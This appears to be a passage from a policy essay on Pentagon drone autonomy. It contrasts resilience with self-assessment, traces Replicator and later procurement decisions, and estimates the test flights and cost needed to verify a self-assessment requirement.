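Resilience and self-assessment are easy to confuse, but a vehicle can have either without the other. A drone that switches to a second navigation system when an attacker disables the first is resilient, because it can carry on. If the second system is much less accurate, however, the drone may no longer be able to do its task. A drone that is only resilient will continue anyway, because it needs self-assessment to detect that continuing has become pointless or dangerous.

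### Replicator and after

In recent years the Pentagon has concentrated on buying large numbers of drones quickly. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced Replicator, a programme to field several thousand inexpensive autonomous vehicles within 18 to 24 months and so offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and people. In late 2024 the Pentagon's innovation unit chose some companies to write software that would make the programme's communications more resilient, and others to write software that would let hundreds or thousands of vehicles coordinate automatically.

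In July 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the services to treat small drones as consumables, more like ammunition than aircraft, and to buy them much faster. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has since taken over Replicator's work. Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy also prioritizes speed.

Operating without a link has more practical importance in these programmes than it had in the roadmaps. Nobody can assign a pilot to each of several thousand drones, and China's military would try to jam whatever links they had. But the headline goals concern numbers, price and delivery dates, which an official can check by counting the drones that arrive. A service could meet all of these goals with drones that cannot detect when they are failing. Treating a drone as ammunition also weakens the financial case for self-assessment, as it did in Ukraine.

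### From advice to a requirement

Neither the Department of Defense's roadmaps nor the Defense Science Board's studies could oblige anyone to build a self-assessing vehicle. The board only advises, and the department's 2011 roadmap states that its scenarios of future missions aren't requirements and that the individual services decide through a separate process which needs to fund. Because budgets were tight, the board's 2016 study proposed ten demonstration projects rather than major new programmes. The board considered its general advice on how to develop and test autonomous systems far more important than any single programme.

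DARPA funded both halves of the problem in separate programmes, one on machine competence and one on flying in denied environments. On the public evidence, the Pentagon has probably never combined the two in a binding requirement with a measure of success and a budget, though it could have done so in unpublished programme documents.

Staff savings are also much easier to justify in a budget. Cutting the number of pilots per patrol from 27 to 20 would have freed 455 pilots across the Air Force's 65 patrols. The benefit of self-assessment is the accidents and mistaken attacks it prevents. To estimate its value, an official would need to know how often links fail, how often the software makes a serious mistake during those failures, and how many of those mistakes the vehicle would catch. The Pentagon publishes none of these figures.

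Under a joint requirement, a vehicle with its link and GPS switched off might have to recognise at least 90 per cent of the cases in which it has left its operating envelope and start a suitable fallback within ten seconds. It might also have to turn back unnecessarily on no more than 1 per cent of the flights on which it stays inside the envelope.

Such a requirement would be expensive to test. To be 95 per cent sure that a vehicle recognises at least 90 per cent of cases, testers would need 29 test flights without a miss, or 46 with one. They would have to repeat this for each important kind of problem, because a vehicle that is good at detecting fog may be bad at detecting damage. Ten kinds would take at least 290 flights. To show with the same confidence that false alarms stay below 1 per cent, testers would need another 299 flights without a false alarm. At an illustrative $20,000 each,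 these 589 flights would cost nearly $12 million for one type of vehicle.

Simulation could replace many of these flights, as the board proposed, if real trials showed it was accurate. But every major change to the vehicle's software could invalidate some of the results, so a programme that updates its software every few weeks would have to keep paying for the tests.
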